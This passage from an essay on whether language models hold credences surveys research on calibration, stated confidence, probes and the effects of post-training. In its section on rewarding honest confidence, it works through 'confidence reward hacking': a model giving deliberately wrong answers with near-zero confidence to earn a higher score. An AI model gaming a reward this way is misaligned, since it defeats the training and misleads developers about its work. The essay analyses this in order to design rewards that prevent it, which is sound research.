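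Hu and Levy propose that the probabilities of strings show a model's linguistic knowledge, or competence, while its answers to questions show its performance, which can fall short of that knowledge. Someone who holds the text claim could adopt this proposal and say that the 0.6 after the fragment is the model's credence that "are" comes next, while the near-certain "are" after the question indicates which word has the highest credence. The two numbers would then conflict no more than a gambler's estimate that a horse has a 60% chance of winning conflicts with her decision to bet on it every time. A model that completes the fragment with "are" but answers "is" would be harder to explain. Hu and Levy tested only models from 2022 or earlier, so their results do not show how often current models do this.

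### Tests with known chances

The best way to test whether token probabilities track the chances of events is to use events whose chances are easy to calculate. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts about someone blindly drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The chance of drawing red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

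They tested twelve instruction-tuned models on many thousands of such prompts, and on word problems, including one about lightning striking a tree in a grove of spruce and cedar. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous kind came closer to the true chances than any of the models. So did a rule that picks random probabilities fairly close to even.

Wagner and Abend's analysis explains part of this. Red is the better guess, though only by one marble, so a model that predicts the best response should choose it every time. But Lovering and colleagues had prompted the models to match their probabilities to the numbers, not to make the best guess. Some of the errors were also bad guesses. When the prompt mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 combinations of numbers, even though half of them had more white marbles than purple.

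The study provides less evidence about base models, for which the text claim is most natural. Their probabilities for the two colours added up to only 0.30 to 0.54 on the marble prompts, because a sentence about a marble can continue in many ways. Lovering and colleagues therefore concentrated on the instruction-tuned versions.

More recent models show a similar concentration. Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, sampled answers from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat about a coin flip and a die roll. Both models answered "heads" and "4" in all five samples for each of two versions of the prompt. This would be a serious failure if the models were supposed to imitate a coin or a die. It is weaker evidence about their credences, because a person who knows that a die is fair does no worse by always guessing 4.

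Token probabilities match the probabilities of events better when the prompt contains a record of earlier events. Gupta and colleagues showed models sequences of flips of a biased coin. The models often started with biased predictions, but given enough flips they updated broadly as Bayes's theorem requires, and their remaining errors came mainly from those initial biases. The flips in the prompt also influenced the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

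*BayesBench* (2026) compares models with an exact standard. A reasoner who begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then sees n heads in t flips, should give the next flip a probability of heads of

(1 + n) / (2 + t).

If all possible biases of a coin are considered equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next flip is 7/12, or about 0.58, after six heads in ten flips, and about 0.60 after 60 heads in 100. The researchers showed each model up to 100 flips of coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to ½, and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1.

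*BayesBench* instructed models to predict the next flip. A larger model that gave heads a probability of 0.95 for the coin with a 75% chance of heads may have been too confident, or it may have estimated the chance accurately and been moving toward always naming the likelier side. We cannot tell which from the token probabilities. Asking the model to state a probability would help if models state their estimates well, which is a separate question. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites a study of health questions by Gu and colleagues in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated ones, especially for smaller models.

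The experiments with sequences of flips are the best evidence that token probabilities can track the frequencies of events. They also come close to meeting Wagner and Abend's condition for observed outcomes, because each new word in the record reports one flip and the record leaves none out. But in a complete record, the probability that the next word is "heads" equals the probability that the next flip lands heads, so these experiments can't show whether the text claim or the world claim is correct.

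A prompt about an incomplete record could separate the probability of a word from the probability of an event. Suppose the prompt says that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and that the person recording the flips omits half the tails. A model that uses this information correctly should give "heads" a probability of 0.75 as the next entry. If the model also has a credence that the next flip will land heads, that credence should be 0.6, and we would have to look for it somewhere other than the next-word probability.

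## Stated confidence, repeated sampling and internal states

If a model has a credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and its next-token probabilities don't reveal it, researchers can try to measure it in other ways. They can ask the model how sure it is, count how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, ask it to judge its own answer, or offer it bets. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate something such as whether a sentence is true.

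These methods can give very different numbers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared most of them on factual questions from TriviaQA, using an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that answered about 60% of the questions correctly. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

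| Source of the confidence | ECE (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Number the model states when asked | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Stated number after training with a scoring rule | 0.02 | 0.86 |

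The scores measure how well each number predicts whether an answer is right, not how closely it matches the model's degree of belief. Credences can be overconfident, so a method that measures them accurately could still score poorly.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Early studies of stated confidence had mixed results, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* recounts. In 2022 Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, using its measured accuracy as the target. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported that the stated confidences of models trained with RLHF were better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models' stated confidences were too high.

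The result depends on how researchers ask. Tian and colleagues proposed asking a model for several guesses and a probability for each. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried this on their Llama model, its expected calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.16. The weights and questions were the same, so at least one of the two sets of stated probabilities differs from whatever credences the model had, unless generating rival answers changed those credences.

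Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether stated confidence responds to evidence as a credence should. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions accompanied by different kinds of text. Good evidence raised the models' stated confidence, but in other tests stated confidence behaved less like a credence. On science questions, a passage about an unrelated subject lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.71, though irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged. On primary-school mathematics problems with no worked solution in the prompt, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 0.92 but was right 24% of the time.

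Their most useful test for comparing methods uses passages that mention the right answer but reach it by guesswork or a vague memory. These passages slightly raised the confidence calculated from token probabilities and from repeated answers. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence went from 0.85 to 0.84, even though its accuracy rose from 67% to 85%. The stated number may have correctly reflected the weakness of the evidence, or it may have left out something that had changed the model's answers. We can't tell which without an independent measure of the model's credence.

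Keeling and Street object that a model's stated confidence is sampled at random. Suppose a model asked about Fincher writes "70%" with probability 0.6, "80%" with probability 0.3 and "50%" with probability 0.1. Even if its credence is exactly 0.7, it will misreport it in four conversations out of ten. So we can't define the model's credence as whatever number it reports.

This shows that the definition is wrong, but stated confidence still has some value as evidence. Keeling and Street accept that we might infer a credence of about 0.95 if a model answered "95%" most often in a hundred trials and nearly all its other answers were within two points. People's reports may vary in the same way around a stable credence.

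Imitation is harder to deal with, because repeating the question doesn't remove it. A model's training text contains many sentences in which people say how sure they are, so the model could learn which numbers usually accompany which kinds of answer without drawing on any state of its own. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that a model asked about its beliefs would decode an internal record of them, since it only needs to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favoured. Before special training, the Llama model mostly gave confidence scores of at least 8 out of 10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues mention Xiong and colleagues' explanation for this pattern, that models learn from text that favours confident expressions.

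One could test for imitation with questions that people find easy but the model often gets wrong. A model that has learned only how confident people sound should state high confidence on these questions, while a model reporting on its own state should give a lower number. A lower number would show that stated confidence carries information about the model itself, though that information might concern its general reliability on that type of question rather than its belief about the particular answer.

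### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its chance of being right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues asked their model for an answer and then for a confidence from 0 to 10. They converted the confidence to a fraction c and rewarded the model with the logarithmic score, which is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. They kept c slightly above 0 and below 1 to avoid infinite penalties. Training reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.02, and the model began to use the lower part of the scale.

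They held the answer fixed while training the confidence. If the reward could also shape the answer, the model could get a higher reward by giving an obviously wrong answer. For example, if its best answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, giving that answer and stating a confidence of 0.7 yields an average logarithmic score of −0.611. Writing nonsense and stating a confidence near 0 yields a higher score, close to 0.

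*Beyond Binary Rewards* deals with this by adding a point for a right answer and using the Brier score for the confidence:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong.

For the same answer, stating 0.7 now earns an average of 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. In general, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so nonsense given with a confidence of 0 earns zero. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and then stating how likely it is.

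Even with a point added for a right answer, the logarithmic score can favor writing nonsense, which scores 0 if the model states zero confidence. With a 0.5 chance of being right, an honest model scores 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, so nonsense is the better choice. With a 0.7 chance, it scores 0.7 − 0.611 = 0.089, so trying to answer is better. The reward therefore encourages the model to give up only on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can occur on practical datasets. They also work out which pairs of rewards for right and wrong answers avoid it.

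Tests of the Brier-based reward used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One or both of the relevant paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the examples. A model trained only to answer correctly had an ECE of 0.37, whereas the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.03 and almost the same accuracy. On six other datasets, their ECEs were 0.46 and 0.21 respectively, compared with 0.40 for the untrained base model. The improvement in calibration therefore carried over to other datasets, but the model trained with the combined reward still often misjudged its reliability on unfamiliar questions.

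Bani-Harouni and colleagues had similarly uneven results. The ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions, which they hadn't used in training. It stayed at about 0.29 on questions about everyday knowledge, although discrimination improved from 0.54 to 0.64. They tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

Training could have taught these models to report credences they already had. Bani-Harouni and colleagues favour a similar view. They think the model's internal state already contained information about truth that the model couldn't use without training. But the reward depends only on whether the stated number matches the model's accuracy. If a model had a credence of 0.9 in answers that were right 60% of the time, the training would teach it to write 0.6. Its credence might also fall to 0.6, as a sensible person's would if she learned how often she was right, but the reward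 doesn't require this.

The stated number also depends on which reward the developers choose. Tan and colleagues compared rewards that all favour stating the true probability but differ in how heavily they penalise numbers above and below it. Models tended to be more overconfident when the reward penalised overconfidence less. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment had a similar result. If two copies of one model learn to state 0.65 and 0.75 for the same answer, they can't both be reporting the credence the model had before that training.

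Developers can use the same idea in reinforcement learning to calibrate output probabilities as well as written confidence. Suppose "Yes" is the right answer to 70% of the questions that a model cannot tell apart. A reward of 1 for each right answer would move all the probability to "Yes". *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that also subtracts the probability the model gave to its answer. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for "Yes" and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for "No", so the probability of "Yes" falls. It settles at 0.7, where the average reward for both answers is zero.

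### Counting repeated answers

Researchers who don't trust a model's stated confidence can instead measure how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that this worked better than any other method they tried that needed no extra training.

The count depends on settings that the user chooses. Keeling and Street point out that the sampling method can distort the count much as temperature does. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p.

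Suppose a model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.7, "Tarantino" 0.2 and "Scott" 0.1, treating each name as one token. With a top-p threshold of 0.8, the program drops "Scott" and names Fincher 78% of the time (0.7 / 0.9). With a threshold of 0.6, it keeps only "Fincher" and names him every time. A researcher could produce almost any degree of agreement above 70% by choosing the settings.

Keeling and Street propose sampling at a temperature of 1 with p = 1, which removes the distortion by drawing from all the tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model learned. But for a one-token answer, the answer's share of the samples converges on the token's probability. With 100 samples, a probability of 0.7 will usually produce a count between 61 and 79, so the count is a noisy estimate of a number the researcher could have read from the model's output.

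Counting therefore has the same problems as token probabilities, including that a model may always give its best guess. Keeling and Street say that researchers still have no positive reason to think that the distribution of a model's answers reliably reflects its credences, though they leave open that someone might provide one.

### Confidence after written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the answer means. Suppose someone asks how old Fincher was when *Fight Club* came out in October 1999. He was born in August 1962, so the answer is 37. Imagine that the model's possible chains fall into three groups:

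| What the chain concludes | Probability of such a chain | Probability of writing "37" after it |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in August 1962, so he was 37 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| He was born in December 1962, so he was 36 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| He was born in 1964, so he was 35 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

To get the overall probability of an answer a, we add up its probability after each chain, weighted by the probability of the chain:

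P(a) = Σ P(chain) × P(a | chain)

For "37" this gives 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.598. But in a single response, the model is almost certain to write the number its chain reached. If the chain ends with the conclusion that Fincher was 36, the model may give "36" a probability of 0.99. The uncertainty was over which chain the model would generate, and that is resolved before it writes the answer.

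van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, give an example in which a model put 0.993 on a wrong answer and 0.004 on the right one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on the questions with missing paragraphs, because the model usually committed to an answer during its reasoning.

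Small differences between these high probabilities can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the same questions, they did this slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence, with discrimination of 0.72 against 0.69. On mathematics problems, though, their discrimination was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

Van Niekerk and colleagues used such differences for training. They generated ten chains for each question and measured the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens at each step of the answer. They then trained the model to prefer chains with larger gaps, without using the correct answers. One model's accuracy on primary-school mathematics problems rose from 54% to 59%, which suggests that the gap carries some information about the quality of the reasoning. The model's ECE barely changed, falling from 0.43 to 0.42.

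The 0.99 after a chain is a poor candidate for a credence about Fincher's age, because it mainly reflects the chain's contents. If someone changed the chain's conclusion to 42, the model would likely give "42" a similar probability.

The spread over chains isn't clearly a credence either. A person who gets a certain sum right 60% of the time may be quite sure of her result each time, so 0.6 describes her reliability better than her confidence. The same could be true of a model. The 0.598 describes what would happen over many responses and can't be found in any one of them. Nakkiran and colleagues also found with base models that agreement between chains can greatly understate accuracy.

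A model can assess its own reasoning if it states its confidence afterwards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the trained model wrote an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a numerical confidence. When the researchers generated several analyses of the same answer, the confidence usually varied little, as one would expect if it reflected a stable state. Leaving out the analysis raised the expected calibration error only from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the reward.

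The researchers also checked whether a model's stated confidences in rival answers summed to more than 1. If it states 0.8 for "37" after one chain of reasoning and 0.7 for "36" after another, the total is 1.5, although at most one answer can be right. The trained model's totals were close to 1 on the kind of question it was trained on, but exceeded 1 on other datasets. This suggests that the model was partly rating the chain it had just written, without accounting for others it might have written.

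### Asking the model to judge its answer

In self-evaluation, researchers ask a model whether a proposed answer is true and take the probability of "True" as the model's confidence in that answer. This separates producing an answer from assessing it. Kadavath and colleagues got good calibration from their largest model with this method.

The probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct is a better candidate for the model's credence in that answer than the probability of the answer itself. A model that has guessed an unknown person's birthday, for example, can then give "True" a low probability. A model could also repeat a popular misconception in every sample and yet judge it false, which would give us some reason to say that it had given an answer it did not believe.

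But the probability of "True" is still a token probability, so turning it into a credence requires a bridge principle. Best guesses also pose the same problem for it as for the probability of "Yes". And people rarely write an answer and immediately call it false, so a model trained on their writing may favour "True" for any answer it has just given.

This method has had mixed results too. It had the highest ECE of the methods in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' comparison table. Their model was much smaller than Kadavath and colleagues' largest and had been post-trained, and either difference might explain the result.

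### Probing internal activations

Probes use a model's internal activations instead of its answers. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is an influential example, which Levinstein and Herrmann describe in detail. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They ran each statement through OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, and recorded the activations at the statement's last token. They then trained a probe to predict from those activations whether the statement was true, giving a number between 0 and 1. When they trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, it was fairly accurate.

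Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the experiment with LLaMA 30B, a larger model. Their probes classified 81–83% of the statements about science correctly. But when they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They then added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the probes' training data, but accuracy on the negated science statements reached only 53–60%.

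A believer who is 95% sure that the earth orbits the sun should be about 5% sure that it doesn't. The probes did worse than chance on negated statements, so they had probably learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". More varied training data would exclude some of these, but researchers can use only statements they know to be true or false, so it is hard to rule out that a probe detects what most educated people accept.

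Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results also show that a probe can generalise poorly. Their probe had an ECE of 0.02 on the kind of question it was trained on, but 0.48 on questions about everyday knowledge, which was worse than the 0.28 of the untrained model's stated confidence.

Even a probe that generalised perfectly might not measure credences. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they aren't his uncle's opinions. Similarly, training rewards the probe for accurate probabilities, whether or not they match the model's credences. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 in a set of statements, 60% of which are true. The best probe will output 0.6 for them. The better the probe predicts truth, the more of the model's overconfidence it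 removes, but a measurement of the model's credences should preserve that overconfidence.

Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that doesn't use truth labels. They train a probe on pairs of opposite statements and penalise it if its two outputs don't add up to 1. To stop it from always outputting 0.5, they also penalise it by the square of the smaller output. As Levinstein and Herrmann explain, this second penalty pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is 60% confident, because outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 incur 0.0001. On Levinstein and Herrmann's datasets, the probes learned to detect which statement in each pair contained a negation.

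Recent evidence is more favourable to the idea that models have belief-like states. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, trained linear probes on several models, including probes on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They applied four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024): accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well. Shifting activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' behaviour, so the models seem to use the information there. Training on varied data also produced directions that worked across subjects, unlike those from the earlier probes, but coherence was only moderate.

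The finding that the direction affects behaviour partly answers the uncle objection, because the uncle never acted on his nephew's forecasts. But it supports belief more than credence, because a direction that separates true from false and affects behaviour could belong to a state that is simply on or off. Keeling and Street make a related point about earlier probes, that a model may represent truth in a belief-like way without attaching a degree of confidence to each proposition. To find a credence, researchers would need to show that intermediate positions along the direction have intermediate effects, for example on how readily the model hedges or checks a fact.

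### Choices between bets

Researchers could also offer the model the £1 tickets on Fincher that Ramsey's and de Finetti's approach suggests. This would distinguish credences that lead to the same best guess, because a model with a credence of 0.7 should refuse a ticket at 80p and one with a credence of 0.99 should accept it. But the model's choice is still text, which Levinstein and Herrmann observe is a much narrower basis for inferring beliefs than the range of things people do. The model may also imitate how cautious people talk about gambling, and it has no obvious use for the money. The wording can matter too, since weaker models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* were often more cautious about actions described as bets. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compare models' stated reasons for choosing between two options with what best explains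 those choices. Researchers could improve the ticket test in a similar way, by comparing the probability a model states with the one that best explains the prices it accepts.

### Cases in which the candidates disagree

Some of the cases below are experimental and others are hypothetical. In each, at least two of the candidates give different numbers, so they can't all be the model's credence in the same proposition at the same time.

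| Candidate | How researchers obtain it | Case of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability after reasoning | Read the probability of the answer at the end of one chain | It is 0.99 for "37" after one chain and 0.99 for "36" after another, while "37" makes up only 60% of repeated answers |
| Frequency over repeated answers | Sample many answers at temperature 1 from all tokens | A model always gives its best guess, so the frequency is 100%, but it states a confidence of 70% |
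| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | When Kim and colleagues supplied right answers based on guesswork, GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions hardly moved, but token probabilities and repeated answers generally showed slightly more confidence |
| Self-evaluation | Read the probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | A model repeats a misconception in every sample but gives "True" a low probability |
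| Probe | Train a classifier on internal activations | A model is 90% confident of statements that are true 60% of the time, and the probe outputs 0.6 |
| Choices between bets | Find the highest price the model will pay | The price falls when the prompt calls the choice a bet, but the stated probability stays the same |

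## What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers post-train almost every model that the public uses. In most experiments, this improves the model's answers but makes its probabilities a worse guide to which answers are right. Researchers disagree about whether the change in the probabilities is a fault. To judge that, we need to know how each stage of training alters them.

### Calibration before and after

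The best-known comparison appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on a subset of the MMLU exam questions, and plotted them against the share of those options that were correct. The two generally matched before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. GPT-4's average score across a range of exams written for people barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% for the post-trained model. RLHF greatly improved its answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

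This comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the training itself or the conversational format in which people use post-trained models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU questions in three conditions. In the first two, the base and post-trained versions of each model received a plain prompt ending in "Answer:". In the third, the post-trained version received the questions in its chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. The table gives averages over the six models.

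| Condition | Accuracy (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The paper describes these changes as increases in ECE of 13.1% from the training and 2.74% from the template, but both figures are percentage points. The training more than tripled the error, and the template then raised it by another 14%. Most of the miscalibration therefore comes from the change in the weights, and the template adds a little more.

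These averages combine models that changed by very different amounts. With the chat template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call all the training between the two versions "instruction tuning", but developers usually apply several kinds of training before they release a model. To find out which of them affect calibration, we have to examine them separately.

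### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning still uses log loss, so the proof that log loss rewards true probabilities still applies. But p is now the frequencies in the example responses. Suppose "Yes" follows the question about Fincher in 70% of ordinary texts, and in the rest the writer makes a joke or changes the subject. If every example response gives a straight and correct answer, a model that matches the examples should give "Yes" a probability close to 1. The probability of "Yes" rises even though the model has learned nothing new about the film.

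This explains why the probabilities change, but not why they become overconfident. Suppose experts wrote the example responses, and the network's evidence favours one answer equally strongly on each of a hundred questions. If the experts gave the favoured answer to 60 of them, the network's log loss is lowest when it gives that answer a probability of 0.6. This holds even if the experts were certain every time, because the network can't distinguish those 60 questions from the other 40. Log loss on correct answers therefore rewards a network for staying calibrated.

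The argument Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration in base models depends on log loss, which instruction tuning also uses, but it may not extend to instruction tuning. They note that it requires the model to have no easy improvement left on the test questions themselves, not just on the training text as a whole. They think this is plausible when such questions make up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. The set of example responses used in instruction tuning is far smaller and narrower. If it contains few exam questions, the training does little to stop the model's confidence on them from drifting.

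Experiments suggest that calibration drifts during instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied label smoothing as a remedy for overconfidence, found that open models became overconfident on MMLU whichever instruction data their developers had used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three models, each trained with ordinary log loss on two instruction sets, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture, and tested on exam questions in 42 languages.

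| Model | ECE of the base model | ECE after OpenHermes | ECE after Tulu3Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

Llama's accuracy rose only from 43.1% to about 44%. In Yoruba, which the instructions did not include, confidence rose with no change in accuracy. The one exception was Mistral's ECE on a second test with up to ten options per question, which fell from 0.150 to about 0.13. Since these runs used no rewards, reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of overconfidence.

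Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to the difference between the tuning data and the test data. They cite a theorem that limits how large a model's calibration error can be on unfamiliar data. The limit is tighter when the model's internal features vary independently, and earlier studies had found that fine-tuning makes these features less diverse. This is suggestive, but a looser limit means only that the error could be larger.

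Two other papers seem to contradict these results. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data in several ways. Training with log loss produced well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning made calibration worse, as did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in a pair without first building a separate model of the ratings. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than log loss did, but the model trained with log loss was much better calibrated, even on data unlike its training data.

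Differences in training data probably explain much of the conflict. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the training examples included the kinds of question on which the researchers measured confidence, each with its correct answer, so log loss penalised the overconfidence they were measuring. Huang and his co-authors trained their models on general instructions and tested them on exams. If so, instruction tuning can preserve or spoil calibration, depending on how closely the tuning data resemble the questions people later ask.

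### Rewards for preferred responses

RLHF replaces log loss with a reward for single responses. Like the linear score, this reward is highest on average when the model always gives the best-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the model would collapse to this response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They add that a collapsed model no longer provides a useful measure of its uncertainty.

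Developers prevent a complete collapse with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y after prompt x, let π(y|x) be the new model's probability, and let r(x, y) be the reward. The developers maximise

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, and β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak and his co-authors show that the best possible model is

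π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can use this formula to replace π₀ in the objective, which then becomes

β ln Z − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*.

Suppose the starting model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.30, the reward for "Yes" is one point higher, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of "Yes" by e², which is about 7.39. The new probability of "Yes" is therefore

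0.70 × 7.39 / (0.70 × 7.39 + 0.30) = 0.945.

With a stronger penalty of β = 1, the probability of "Yes" would be 0.864, and with β = 0.1 it would exceed 0.9999. If raters had wrongly preferred "No" by one point, the probability of "Yes" would have fallen to 0.24 at β = 0.5.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model supplying the prior probabilities and the reward serving as the evidence. In this interpretation, the evidence is that a response is good by the standard of the reward, and raters may prefer a response for its length, tone or manners. The 0.945 is therefore better understood as the probability that a response would be "Yes", given that it is the sort of response that earns high rewards, than as the model's updated credence that Fincher directed the film. It reflects whether he did only to the extent that the reward depends on the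 truth.

Rewards can also favour confidence itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that the models developers train to predict ratings often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the starting model answers "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "Probably" with probability 0.4, and the unhedged answer gets one extra point of reward. At β = 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.92, so the model hedges only 8% of the time even though it has learned nothing more about the film.

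The formula shows the direction of the change and what it depends on, but nobody can use it to calculate how far a real model's probabilities have moved, because it describes the optimum and developers usually stop training well before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Early stopping also keeps the model near its old probabilities, but the proof doesn't cover it.

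### Rewards for right answers

In RLVR, a program checks each final answer, so the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. This doesn't protect calibration, because a right answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

Ma and colleagues describe the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The training program samples several responses to a question and rewards each correct one with 1 and each incorrect one with 0. It then scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are correct. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response scores (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = 0.58 and each incorrect one scores −1.73. The program then makes the correct responses more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. If all eight are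 correct, every score is zero and the question has no further effect.

When a network cannot tell apart a group of questions and "Yes" is right for 70% of them, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one moves all the probability to "Yes" unless there is a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Even with a penalty, most of this shift may remain. The average reward is 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", and with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, this gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by e⁴, or about 55. A model that started with a calibrated probability of 0.70 would end at 0.992, although "Yes" is still right only 70% of the time.

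Without a bonus for varied responses, an optimal model puts probability only on the best responses, as Korbak and his co-authors say. Ma and his co-authors claim to prove something stronger, that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is false when a question has several correct responses, because a model can divide its probability among them in any way and earn the same reward. The problem remains, though, because a model can spread its probability over many ways of writing "Yes" and still never write "No".

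Ma and his co-authors trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They were concerned that ECE can fall simply because a model gets more answers right, so they counted only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. Calibration error measured this way rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training, which is less surprising given that Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained.

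*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* offers a reason why RLVR cannot repair such a model. The researchers drew 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models before applying RLVR. In almost every response, the token stating the decision had a probability extremely close to 1, whether or not the decision was right. The probability saturates this way when a model has already reached its conclusion in its written reasoning. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence.

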